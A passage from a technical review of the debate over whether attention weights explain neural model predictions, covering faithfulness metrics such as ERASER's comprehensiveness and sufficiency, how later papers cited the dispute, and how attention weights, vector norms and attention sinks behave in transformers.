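- **Linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of one another. It follows that a heatmap can be faithful under certain circumstances.

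They leave evaluating these assumptions to later work. They place Jain and Wallace under the prediction assumption, because the two presented different weights for the same text and nearly the same decision. This fits only loosely, because the corollary rules out methods that produce different explanations for similar cases, whereas Jain and Wallace supplied the alternative weights themselves.

Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the model assumption, since their adversary imitates the base model's predictions with different attention weights. Taken literally, this assumption is false. A program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks up products in a table always give the same answers, though they use different methods. This is another reason not to treat a successful adversary as proof that the base model's heatmap is wrong.

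Serrano and Smith's erasure test relies on the linearity assumption. Erasing the top-ranked items tests whether a heatmap correctly shows which parts matter, but the ranking only makes full sense if each part contributes independently, which the words in a phrase like *never funny* don't.

### Whether a counterexample settles anything

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers mostly use these assumptions to argue that a method isn't faithful, by constructing a case in which it violates one of them. Some of the work Jacovi and Goldberg cite also shows that attention maps can mislead people who inspect them.

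Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider it unproductive to reject explanation methods by finding counterexamples. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which by the pigeonhole principle means the two will diverge on some inputs. A thorough enough search will therefore find a counterexample to any method. They expect such rejections to continue and call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn".

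The pigeonhole principle shows only that if there are more possible ways of reasoning than possible explanations, at least two ways of reasoning must share an explanation. The two invented texts with attention weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) are an example. But an explanation can leave something out and still be true. "The model relied on *waste*" can be true of two models that differ in every other respect. An omission makes an explanation false only if the missing detail contradicts something the explanation claims, for example that the prediction would change if *waste* had less weight. Whether counterexamples must exist therefore depends on how much the explanation claims.

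The argument is stronger for scores meant to give each word's separate contribution, because no set of such scores can be fully accurate when words interact. There are exceptions, such as the scores obtained by multiplying each hidden state's attention weight by its output score in Jain and Wallace's classifier.

Negative results are also informative. One counterexample refutes the claim that a method is reliable on every text, and people who show heatmaps without checking them depend on that claim. But it doesn't show how often a heatmap will mislead them. For that, a study has to report how many texts fail, which ones, and how another method does on the same texts. The papers in the dispute reported much of this, and their yes-or-no verdicts were mostly confined to the titles. Jain and Wallace found that their search for alternative attention weights was less successful on positive diabetes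 cases, and Serrano and Smith counted how often gradients beat attention for each model.

Jacovi and Goldberg want criteria for deciding when an explanation method is faithful enough to be useful. They suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, since a method might be faithful for film reviews but not for question answering. It could also be graded by region of the input space, down to single inputs. They leave the formula to other researchers.

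These grades would serve different people. A developer choosing between methods can use an average for the model and task. The judge is deciding about one defendant, and can't tell from a method being faithful in 90% of cases whether it is faithful in this one.

Besides a score, a useful grade would need to include the explanation's claim about the model, the changes to the input or the model that test this claim, and the amount of error the intended use can tolerate. Researchers should set the error limit before they see the results, or almost any method could pass as "sufficiently faithful". Readers would also need the score of a random explanation for comparison and the spread of scores across inputs, because an average can hide a group of inputs on which the method fails.

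### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The best-known scores of this kind come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a group that included both Jain and Wallace. Their benchmark consists of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer, called rationales. They measure agreement with these passages separately from faithfulness. For faithfulness they use two scores:

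- comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ
- sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here m(x)ⱼ is the probability the model gives its predicted class j for the text x, r is the highlighted part, and x \ r is the text without it. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the probability falls when the highlighted words are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that the highlighted words alone produce nearly the same probability.

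In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives *dull and never funny* a 0.95 probability of being negative, and two explanations each highlight one word.

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only this word | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| dull | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

Comprehensiveness favours *never*, because removing it leaves *dull and funny*, which gives the classifier no clear verdict. Sufficiency favours *dull*, which is nearly enough for a negative verdict by itself. Both choices are reasonable, because removing a word and keeping only that word are different tests.

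If *funny* on its own has a 0.05 probability of being negative, highlighting both words raises comprehensiveness to 0.90. Longer rationales tend to score better, so DeYoung and colleagues compare methods at fixed lengths. They average the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words by importance, and do the same for random rankings. They also describe a simpler version with a single cut-off, the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, which brings human annotation back into a measure of faithfulness.

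They applied the scores to attention, gradients and LIME, on classifiers with an attention layer over an LSTM. In most of these classifiers, the LSTM read the output of BERT, an early transformer. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129, 0.097 | 0.142, 0.112 | 0.187, 0.093 | 0.058, 0.330 |
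| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037, 0.122 | 0.059, 0.136 | 0.212, 0.014 | 0.034, 0.122 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.080, 0.217 | 0.124, 0.226 | 0.223, 0.143 | 0.072, 0.224 |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 0.105, 0.583 | 0.180, 0.472 | 0.437, 0.389 | 0.081, 0.487 |

Gradients were more comprehensive than attention on all seven datasets, which DeYoung and colleagues consider consistent with the findings of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith. But attention had better sufficiency than gradients on five of the seven, so which method is rated more faithful often depends on the score used. Attention had better sufficiency than a random ranking on only three datasets.

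Of the three methods, attention agreed best with the human rationales on five datasets. A researcher who treated this agreement as a sign of faithfulness would usually have picked attention, but LIME usually scored best on comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that their scores are the best possible, and they say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

They computed no faithfulness scores for models that extract a snippet and then classify only that snippet. They regard these models as faithful by construction, but the fourth guideline warns about this kind of claim. The extractor processes the whole text, so its choice of snippet could encode its prediction, much as the LSTM's attention weights could pass context to the simpler model in the guide test.

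In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg describe several ways highlighted text fails as an explanation. They now find the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They argue that an explanation should identify what caused the model's decision, and that these causes should also match what people will take the explanation to mean.

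### Objections to the two scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both test models on unfamiliar inputs, and the problem is probably worse for sufficiency. Keeping the top 1% of a 300-word text leaves three words, and few models have trained on texts like that. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) raises this objection and proposes soft versions of both scores, which hide part of each word's vector depending on the word's importance instead of deleting whole words.

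The same drop in probability can also mean different things for different models. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) therefore rescales the scores using the model's output for a blank input, then divides them by the score of a random baseline, so that values above 1 are better than chance.

A measure can also favour explanation methods that resemble it, as *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns about some measures. LIME masks words, which is close to what comprehensiveness does, and this may explain some of LIME's lead in the benchmark.

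No ground truth exists to settle these doubts. Chan and colleagues (2022) found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency picked out faithful rationales better than the other measures they compared. This is some evidence for the two measures, but the comparison needs rationales already accepted as faithful. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) nevertheless uses both scores and describes its chosen metrics as widely recognised as reliable and effective.

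### Choosing a test by what the explanation claims

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the conflict between *never* and *dull* is general. They prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

Infidelity measures how poorly importance scores predict the size of changes in the output. For each of many changes to the input, one adds up the scores of the altered parts, subtracts the actual drop in the output, and squares the difference. Suppose *never* and *dull* are scored by how much the output drops when each is deleted alone, 0.45 and 0.05. The error is then zero when only one word is deleted. When both are deleted, the scores add up to 0.50 but the output drops by 0.90, so the squared error is 0.16.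 The infidelity of the same scores therefore depends on which deletions one tries.

Shanklin and colleagues express eight measures of faithfulness in a common three-part form: the altered inputs to compare with the original, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the rule for combining the results. They argue that most of the disagreement comes from choices that the word "faithful" leaves open, rather than measurement error. Highlighting a word can mean that the prediction depends on it or that the word alone is enough for the prediction, and a heatmap doesn't show which. This suggests that a faithfulness score means little until someone has decided what the explanation is meant to show.

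Their example is credit, where US lenders must give the "principal reasons" for refusing an applicant. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values. These values divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved profile's score among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Each of the first two factors gets a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

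Looking at one factor at a time doesn't always work either. If two problems are each enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither is identified as a cause. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice must depend on the purpose of the notice, and that here its purposes favor different choices. Their framework covers only tests that alter the input, not tests that alter the attention weights.

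### Faithfulness to within a tolerance

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write two of the missing choices into the definition. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds such models. In their August 2026 paper, a method that assigns importance scores is faithful with respect to a particular model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

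- **Agreement.** The scores predict the effects of the interventions to within ξ. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ the change that the scores imply, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- **Validity.** The model's training covered interventions of this kind, either because it saw such altered states or because the training objective explicitly accounted for them.

In the example, the scores 0.45 and 0.05 are faithful for single deletions at any tolerance ξ. If the family also includes deleting both words, they are faithful only if ξ is at least 0.40. The two results do not contradict each other, and stating the tolerance for each family is more informative than a plain yes or no.

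The definition partly supports each side of the attention dispute. A weight is not a prediction about the output, so a heatmap cannot be tested for agreement until someone states what change each weight implies. But shuffled and adversarial weights fail the validity condition, because the classifiers never trained on them. The condition turns Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to substituted weights into a formal requirement. It would also rule out much of the evidence one can gather about an ordinary model, including most deletion tests.

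The definition favours models like Guide Labs' own Steerling-8B, a language model trained to restore hidden words. Its training inputs already have words missing, so it is suited to handling such inputs. Designing a model this way is legitimate, but Jacovi and Goldberg's fourth guideline still applies to the result.

How demanding Madsen and colleagues' definition is depends on which interventions are tested. If they are all single deletions, for example, scores that record the effects of those deletions satisfy it trivially. A stricter definition in the same paper, of inherent interpretability, avoids this by requiring predictions made without running the model on the altered input. It also requires accurate human descriptions of the model's internal variables. A variable labeled "sports" that also encodes gender would fail this requirement, even if its numerical effect were exactly right.

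Finally, a single intervention outside the tolerance still makes a method unfaithful, although Jacovi and Goldberg wanted counterexamples to count for less. Reporting the tolerance that holds for, say, 95% of inputs would be closer to the graded measure of faithfulness they had in mind.

### Recent use of the measures

Researchers have since applied sufficiency to the reasoning that language models write before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures it by how uncertain a separate reference model is about the answer when given the written reasoning. Like the guide test, this shows how informative the text is, not whether the original model used it. To measure how much the original model's answer depends on the reasoning, the paper uses gradients and blocks attention to parts of the text.

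El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, use the original ERASER measures. They trained a transformer to predict which human rights articles a court case involves, with and without a training penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. They ranked words with SHAP, kept the top 1% and masked the rest. Over five random seeds, average sufficiency worsened from 0.129 to 0.160 with the penalty, while comprehensiveness barely changed. A control penalty with randomly paired words worsened sufficiency in the same way, so the penalty's stereotype content was not responsible.

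Running five seeds was worthwhile because the penalty seemed to improve classification on one seed but not on average. It is less clear what the sufficiency scores measure. Without the penalty, keeping 10% of the words instead of 1% only moved the score from 0.129 to 0.128, and with the penalty the score got worse, from 0.160 to 0.180. If the top words carried the evidence, keeping ten times as many should have brought the output closer to the original. The scores may largely reflect how each model responds to almost entirely masked text. El Kacemi and colleagues leave the question of whether the model's reasoning changed to tests without masking.

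Researchers still need reminding that agreement with humans is not the same as faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise three types of brain tumour in MRI scans, using either ordinary training or a method that encourages heatmaps to stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The darkest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in 36.02% of cases with this method, compared with 27.24% with ordinary training.

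The tests of faithfulness did not show a matching improvement. When pixels were restored in order of importance, a test similar to sufficiency, the score rose from 0.73 to 0.78 (higher is better). When they were deleted in that order, a test similar to comprehensiveness, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better). A third measure stayed at 0.57. The differences are small and come from one dataset, one architecture and one random seed. Akter and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement with annotations separately from the model's reliance on the pixels marked as important, and reporting any disagreement between measures.

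Earlier work had shown that one can predict the type of tumour in the scans Akter and colleagues used from parts of the image outside the tumour. For pituitary tumours, both of their classifiers were right more than 94% of the time, but the darkest point of the heatmap was in the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. Akter and colleagues do not claim that the classifiers rely on areas outside the tumour. If the classifiers do, a heatmap confined to the tumour would satisfy a radiologist but misrepresent the model.

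## What each side conceded and how the papers have been cited since

The two sides argued publicly and commented on each other's work, and they came to agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Some later papers that cite them omit those agreements.

### How the exchange went

Pinter wrote the first blog post after Goldberg, who later co-wrote the guidelines on faithfulness, had commented on the idea behind it. Jain replied with another post. According to Jain and Wiegreffe's talk, Pinter mainly argued that "explanation" can mean many things, that rank correlation is not always a suitable measure and the experiments lacked baselines, and that substituting other weights is different from finding a model that would compute them.

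In his reply to the second argument, Jain asked whether gradients and leave-one-out scores agree with each other. He also conceded that rank correlation ignores the size of the scores, so a long tail of unimportant words can lower it. Jain and Wallace address both points in their revised paper. Wiegreffe and Pinter then dropped their objection to rank correlation from their full paper and called the rank correlation experiments convincing. They don't explain the change, but the revision is the most likely reason.

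Wiegreffe and Pinter ran the missing baselines themselves, which was fairly easy because Jain and Wallace had released their code and data splits. On all six datasets, their retrained classifiers came within 0.022 of the F1 scores Jain and Wallace had reported. They estimate that the whole study took about 250 training runs of 10 to 120 minutes each, nearly all on one GPU. They also released their code.

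Jain and Wallace thank Pinter and Wiegreffe for comments on earlier versions of their paper, and mention productive discussions with Serrano, whose erasure tests came out the same year. Wiegreffe and Pinter in turn thank Jain and Wallace for their "active engagement" and the quality of their code.

Both sides had also presented attention as interpretable before 2019. Jain and Wallace admit in a footnote to earlier work of this kind, a 2016 paper on text classification by Zhang, Marshall and Wallace. It used supervised attention, meaning attention trained on what people marked as important. Wiegreffe had co-written the paper on medical codes that Jain and Wallace list among their targets. In the 2023 talk, Jain said he cared about the question because he wanted to help curators find the relevant parts of documents.

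Jain and Wiegreffe also worked together on a 2020 paper about building faithfulness into a model. Their model uses attention to select part of the text and then classifies only that part. (Researchers in mechanistic interpretability later had a similar public exchange over activation patching.)

### Who claimed what

The dispute was about several claims, and the two sides divided differently on each.

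| Claim | Jain and Wallace | Wiegreffe and Pinter | Evidence and later objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| In BiLSTM models, attention weights agree poorly with importance scores | Assert it | Accept it | Average τ of at most 0.47. Neely and colleagues object that importance scores also disagree with one another |
| Very different weights can give the same prediction | Assert it for many texts, with positive diabetes cases as an exception | Concede that such weights exist, but contest how extreme they are and whether weights that no model computed should count | Jain and Wallace searched text by text. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models, which kept their F1 while attending elsewhere |
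| The original weights then cannot explain the prediction | Assert it, but allow that a prediction may have several sufficient explanations | Reject it for plausible explanations, and accept the requirement for faithful ones | Mostly a matter of definition |
| Attention weights are useless as explanations | Come close to it in the title and abstract, but not in the discussion | Contest it | An LSTM's weights helped a simpler model, which shows that they pick out useful words but not that the LSTM relied on them |
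| The results hold beyond recurrent models | Do not claim it | Did not test it | Attention agreed much better with importance scores when the encoder did not mix words |

The most important concession comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter, who write that they have confirmed Jain and Wallace's hypothesis that adversarial weights can be found for LSTMs on some classification tasks. They say this should give pause to anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model connects inputs to outputs. They add that it does not invalidate earlier research meant only to produce plausible rationales.

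By 2023 Wiegreffe was also more cautious about the evidence for attention. The original paper had counted a concave curve in the adversary test as support for attention. The joint talk adds a second reading, that the curve would not support using attention because the changes in prediction are small in absolute terms and the attention weights vary a lot between random seeds. The evidence doesn't settle which reading is better, because nobody had said in advance how large a change would count.

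Jain and Wiegreffe list the points they had always agreed on. Both groups wanted faithful explanations of single predictions, found adversarial weights, and thought that whether attention is an explanation depends on the dataset and the model. They jointly conclude that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They also say that researchers have to convince their audience that the properties they test for are meaningful, since there is no ground truth to check against.

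### The titles and the texts

*Attention is not Explanation* has an unqualified title, and its abstract is nearly as broad, concluding that standard attention modules "do not provide meaningful explanations". Neither mentions recurrent networks. The introduction limits the claim with the phrase "at least for RNN-based models", and the discussion calls the ability of attention to explain predictions "at best, questionable", especially with a complex encoder. Someone who reads only the abstract would therefore think the claim applies to attention in general, although the experiments support a claim about attention on top of a particular kind of encoder.

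*Attention is not not Explanation* has the opposite problem. Read literally, the title denies only that Jain and Wallace proved their case, as the abstract also says. But it's easy to misread as "attention is explanation", which Wiegreffe and Pinter never claim. In an article for a general audience the following April, they say that nobody can tell with certainty what attention weights reveal about models in general, and they advise researchers to test their own task.

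Yet in the same article Wiegreffe and Pinter introduce attention by saying that a higher weight means a word, or rather the vector at its position, was more important for the prediction. Jain and Wallace had disputed the claim about words, and Serrano and Smith's erasure tests count against the claim about vectors. It is not surprising that others describe attention this way when even Wiegreffe and Pinter did so to be brief.

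### How a survey summarised the debate

The fullest account of what followed is *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 28 works that explicitly take up the dispute. By its table, 22 of these ran experiments, 15 of the 22 included text classification or sentiment analysis, and 9 included a transformer. Bibal and colleagues complain that most contributions rest on one or two tasks that the researchers chose, with different architectures around the attention layer, and that papers from different areas often don't cite each other.

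Bibal and colleagues summarize the two original papers briefly and omit some of the conditions. They write that shuffling the weights leaves the prediction unchanged except in rare cases, whereas Jain and Wallace say only that the effects are often modest. Bibal and colleagues also quote Wiegreffe and Pinter's line that attention is *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, and take it to mean that several plausible explanations can be equally faithful. They don't mention that Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the demand for exclusivity when the question is faithfulness, or that Wiegreffe and Pinter's own trained adversaries succeeded. A reader would think that Wiegreffe and Pinter had simply rejected the second half of the critique.

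The survey by Bibal and colleagues covers the later literature better. It notes that Neely and colleagues criticized the one experiment both sides had accepted, the correlation with importance scores. It also reports that Ju and colleagues (2021) make a harsher version of the rebuttal's main objection, arguing that a model with manipulated weights doesn't count as a trained model, so the manipulation is meaningless. This argument goes too far, because manipulating the weights still shows how much the output depends on them.

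Some studies in the survey asked people about heatmaps. Vashishth and colleagues, for example, had judges decide whether the three highest-weighted words in each of 200 samples were relevant to the prediction. The judges agreed closely, with a Cohen's κ (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.8. Bibal and colleagues take this as a sign that the top words can form a plausible explanation. But κ would be just as high if the judges had agreed that most of the words were irrelevant, so plausibility depends on the share of words they judged relevant.

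Bibal and colleagues also answer Bastings and Filippova's question of why anyone would use attention when saliency methods exist. They reply that models already learn attention to improve performance, so it would be convenient if it also explained them, and that the debate has prompted work on making it do so. One proposal they favour is supervised attention. One version adds a training penalty for differences between the model's attention and that of human readers, and several studies found that this also improved performance.

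Supervised attention should make heatmaps more plausible, but there is no reason to expect it to make them more faithful. In an experiment the survey describes, Pruthi and colleagues trained models on gender-biased data with a penalty for attending to words such as pronouns. The models kept using those words, but the heatmaps no longer showed them, which misled people into thinking the models were unbiased. Supervised attention uses the same kind of penalty, though not to mislead. A model trained to attend where people do can still keep the evidence it actually uses in the hidden states at those positions.

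### Citing the critique as settled

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, start from Jain and Wallace's result and do not cite the rebuttal. They write that attention does not correlate with gradient-based importance and is therefore not faithful, though Jain and Wallace had reported weak correlations. Akula and Zhu then ask whether attention helps people understand a model in cases where it *is* faithful.

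They recruited 180 people from a psychology subject pool, none with a background in computer vision, and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Everyone saw images and the predictions of VGG-16, a convolutional network, on a dataset of bird photographs. Eight of the groups also saw explanations, each from a different method. Participants then had to judge on which images the network would be right and on which it would be wrong. Five of the methods produce heatmaps of the image. The other three explain differently:

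- TCAV estimates how much a human-named concept, such as stripes, mattered to the prediction.
- CEM identifies what had to be present in the image and what had to be absent.
- CVE shows how the image would have to change for the network to decide otherwise.

People shown heatmaps did not predict the network's successes and failures significantly better than people shown no explanations. People shown TCAV or CVE explanations did significantly better than those shown heatmaps. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. Their confidence and their sense of understanding the network did not differ significantly between the groups. In another test, participants rated the reliability of three networks from their explanations, and heatmaps again did no better than no explanations.

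But none of this concerns attention weights, since VGG-16 has no attention mechanism. Akula and Zhu use "attention" to mean saliency maps, including those from LIME, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients) and a propagation method. Jain and Wallace compared attention with methods of this kind, and Bastings and Filippova recommend them in its place. If the result holds up, it counts against saliency maps as an aid to users, but the critique of attention gives no particular reason to expect it. The result is also little evidence about faithfulness, because a heatmap may correctly show that the network relied on the bird without helping anyone guess whether it identified the right species.

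Bibal and colleagues cite Galassi and colleagues (2020), who warn in their survey that conclusions about attention in images may not apply to text.

### Treating the question as open

Other papers cite both sides without trying to settle the dispute, and their citations are not always accurate. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments and that neither has definitive theoretical support. It also cites evidence that attention in transformers follows sentence syntax, which it takes to contradict Jain and Wallace. The evidence doesn't contradict them, because their claim was about why a recurrent model made a single prediction, and a component can track syntax in general without showing why the model made that prediction.

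*Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) recalls that the critique "surprised the field" and credits Wiegreffe and Pinter with showing that the answer depends on the definition of explanation. It then treats the sensitivity to changed weights as a technical weakness to be fixed, and notes that nobody had yet proposed a way to fix it directly. But even if a model's attention is robust to perturbation, it may not show which words the model used.

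The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations has caught on to some extent. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) uses the term "plausibility" in its title and cites Wiegreffe and Pinter, Serrano and Smith, and Jacovi and Goldberg.

### Using attention anyway

Meanwhile, people still build models whose attention weights are meant to explain their output. These examples show that the case for doing so differs a lot from model to model, but not how common the practice is.

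In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues predict which laws apply to a legal case. Each law has its own attention mechanism, as each billing code did in the medical model, and its query comes from the text of the law. When the model predicts a law, they use the attention weights to find the sentences in the case description that were "most responsible" for the prediction.

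Pawar and colleagues' design avoids the biggest problem from 2019 because the encoder turns each sentence into a vector separately, so each attention weight applies to a single sentence. Taking the query from a second text also makes attention more likely to affect the output. But the weights can't show whether a sentence counted for or against the law, and because the final layers are nonlinear, a sentence's effect need not be proportional to its weight. Pawar and colleagues test their explanations with an automatic counterfactual method and with human judges.

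Their reason for wanting explanations is more worrying. They expect users to discard predicted laws whose explanations make no sense, because these are more likely to be mistakes. This may well improve accuracy, but it filters predictions by plausibility. Users will keep a wrong prediction if its explanation looks sensible, as with the prediction about the defendant in Jacovi and Goldberg's courtroom example.

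Zhang and von Delft (2025), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, simulate electrons on an 8 × 8 lattice and train a small transformer-like model to tell which of nine combinations of temperature and doping (the density of charge carriers) a snapshot came from. Their aim, instead, is to learn about the physics, so patterns that hold across many snapshots matter more to them than the explanation of any single one.

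They describe attention-based models as a source of interpretable insights, but they also changed the model to make it easier to interpret. Their preferred version leaves out the nonlinear layers that transformers normally have between attention blocks, which lets them interpret the stack of attention blocks as a physical process unfolding in steps. They also train baseline models with the learned attention switched off, leaving only a fixed preference for nearby sites. This is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform-weights control. The control with different random seeds would be at least as useful here, because a pattern that disappears in a second training run is unlikely to reflect the physics.

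## What attention weights show in transformers

The classifiers in the dispute compute attention once, just before the final layer, whereas a transformer computes it in every layer, usually several times per layer. From 2019 onwards, researchers asked the dispute's questions about transformer weights too, such as whether large weights mark the inputs that matter and whether other weights could have given the same output.

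### Heads, values and the residual stream

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each position. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. First, several attention mechanisms (heads) move information between positions. Then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each position separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vectors instead of replacing them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

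In Jain and Wallace's classifier, everything that reaches the final layer goes through one weighted sum. In a transformer, the vector at each position also carries its earlier content forward, bypassing the attention heads, and the attention weights don't show how much of the result comes from that earlier content.

For one head, the output at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with αᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

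Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The head computes a query q from the position that receives information and a key k from each position that might supply it, and d is the number of entries in each. The vector f(xⱼ) is what the head would add at position i if all the weight were on j. It comes from other matrices than the query and key do, so a large weight can multiply a tiny vector. Here is an invented example with two tokens:

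| Token | Weight α | f(x) | Length of f(x) | α × f(x) | Length of α × f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
| second | 0.2 | (4, −3) | 5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 |

The first token has four times the weight of the second but contributes less than half as much to the head's output. That output, (1.04, −0.28), points in almost the same direction as the second token's vector. A heatmap of the weights would show the first token dark and the second nearly white.

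### Large weights on small vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring an input's contribution by the length of α × f(x), the attention weight times the transformed input vector, instead of by α alone. They tested this measure on BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a typical head, the length of f(x) varied by about 22% around its average, so weights and contributions differed to some extent everywhere.

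Attention weight and contribution differed most for the separator, a marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. Clark and colleagues had found earlier that the separator gets very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of its vector and found that the separator contributed little, because its vectors are short and tend to be shorter where the weights are larger. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

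They also found that BERT discounts common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than smaller weights. Vector length tended to rise with word rarity (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the weights showed almost no relation to frequency (0.06). In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths gave more accurate word alignments than the weights. So some of the poor alignments that Ding and colleagues had extracted from attention came from using the weights alone.

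The length of a vector is still only a rough measure of importance, because it ignores direction. Suppose a later layer responds only to how far its input extends along (0.6, 0.8). In the example above, the first token then contributes 0.4 and the second contributes 0, so the weights happen to rank the two tokens correctly and the lengths do not. In Jain and Wallace's classifier, one could multiply each weight by an output score because there was a single output direction, θ. A head in the middle of a transformer has no such direction until someone specifies which later component they care about.

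### Attention sinks

Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for a position, such as the separator, that draws a lot of attention whatever the text is about. Sinks probably arise because softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head that has nothing useful to move still has to put its weight somewhere. Putting it on a position with a short vector has little effect on the head's output. Clark and colleagues had guessed that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing, and Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements support this.

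A large attention weight on a full stop can mean different things in different models, even though the heatmaps would look alike. In Mohankumar and colleagues' LSTMs, the hidden states at punctuation may have summarised the context. BERT also gives punctuation large weights, but the vectors those weights multiply contribute little.

A large weight on a sink still shows that the head is mostly switched off for this token, since a head that puts 95% of its weight there has only 5% left for everything else. The weight is not evidence that the sink is a reason for the model's answer, though someone used to heatmaps would read it that way.

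### When the weights are not unique

The 2019 dispute centered on the existence of different attention weights that give the same prediction. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved a stronger version of this result for a single head. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output uniquely determines them. A BERT head passes its result through only 64 dimensions, so for a text of 128 tokens, new weights have to satisfy at most 64 equations to leave the output unchanged, plus one to add up to 1. The weights can therefore vary in at least 63 dimensions without changing the output, so they are not identifiable.

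The counting argument for the LSTM classifier was similar, but it required the new weights to preserve only the final score. In the transformer, they preserve the head's whole output, so nothing later in the model changes. The proof does not show how far the weights can move, and Brunner and colleagues note that a weight near zero can be reduced only slightly.

They therefore split the weights into a part that affects the head's output, which they call effective attention, and a part that doesn't. In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for texts under 64 tokens, but beyond that their correlation fell as texts grew longer. In effective attention, the middle-layer peak on the separator disappeared, as did the sharp peaks on punctuation in the last few layers. This fits the vector lengths, because if f(x) were exactly zero for some token, its weight would belong entirely to the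 part that doesn't affect the output. Effective attention also accounts for cancellation, which vector lengths miss. If two tokens with equal weights contribute equal and opposite vectors, both look important by length, although together they add nothing.

Two later papers object to parts of this argument. *On explaining with attention matrices* points out that effective attention can have negative values, so it is no longer a probability distribution, and defines another projection that does produce one. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof ignores how the model produces its weights. Any alternative weights must also come from queries and keys, and with softmax included, whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the dimension of those vectors.

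The second objection is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that Jain and Wallace used weights no model had computed. It matters when asking whether the model could have attended differently, but less when reading a heatmap, because the reader already has the weights and doesn't need to recover them from the output. The useful result for that reader is that some of what the shading shows has no effect on the output, whether or not the model could have produced the alternative weights.

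### Combining the layers

The weights in a transformer's upper layers apply to vectors that already combine information from many tokens, as an LSTM's hidden states do. Brunner and colleagues found strong mixing in BERT, although the token at a position usually still contributed more than any other to the vector there. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tried to trace the weights back through the layers to the input.

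Their first method, attention rollout, averages the weights over the heads of a layer to get a matrix W with one row per position. It then accounts for the residual stream by mixing in the identity matrix I, as if half of each vector came from its own position:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

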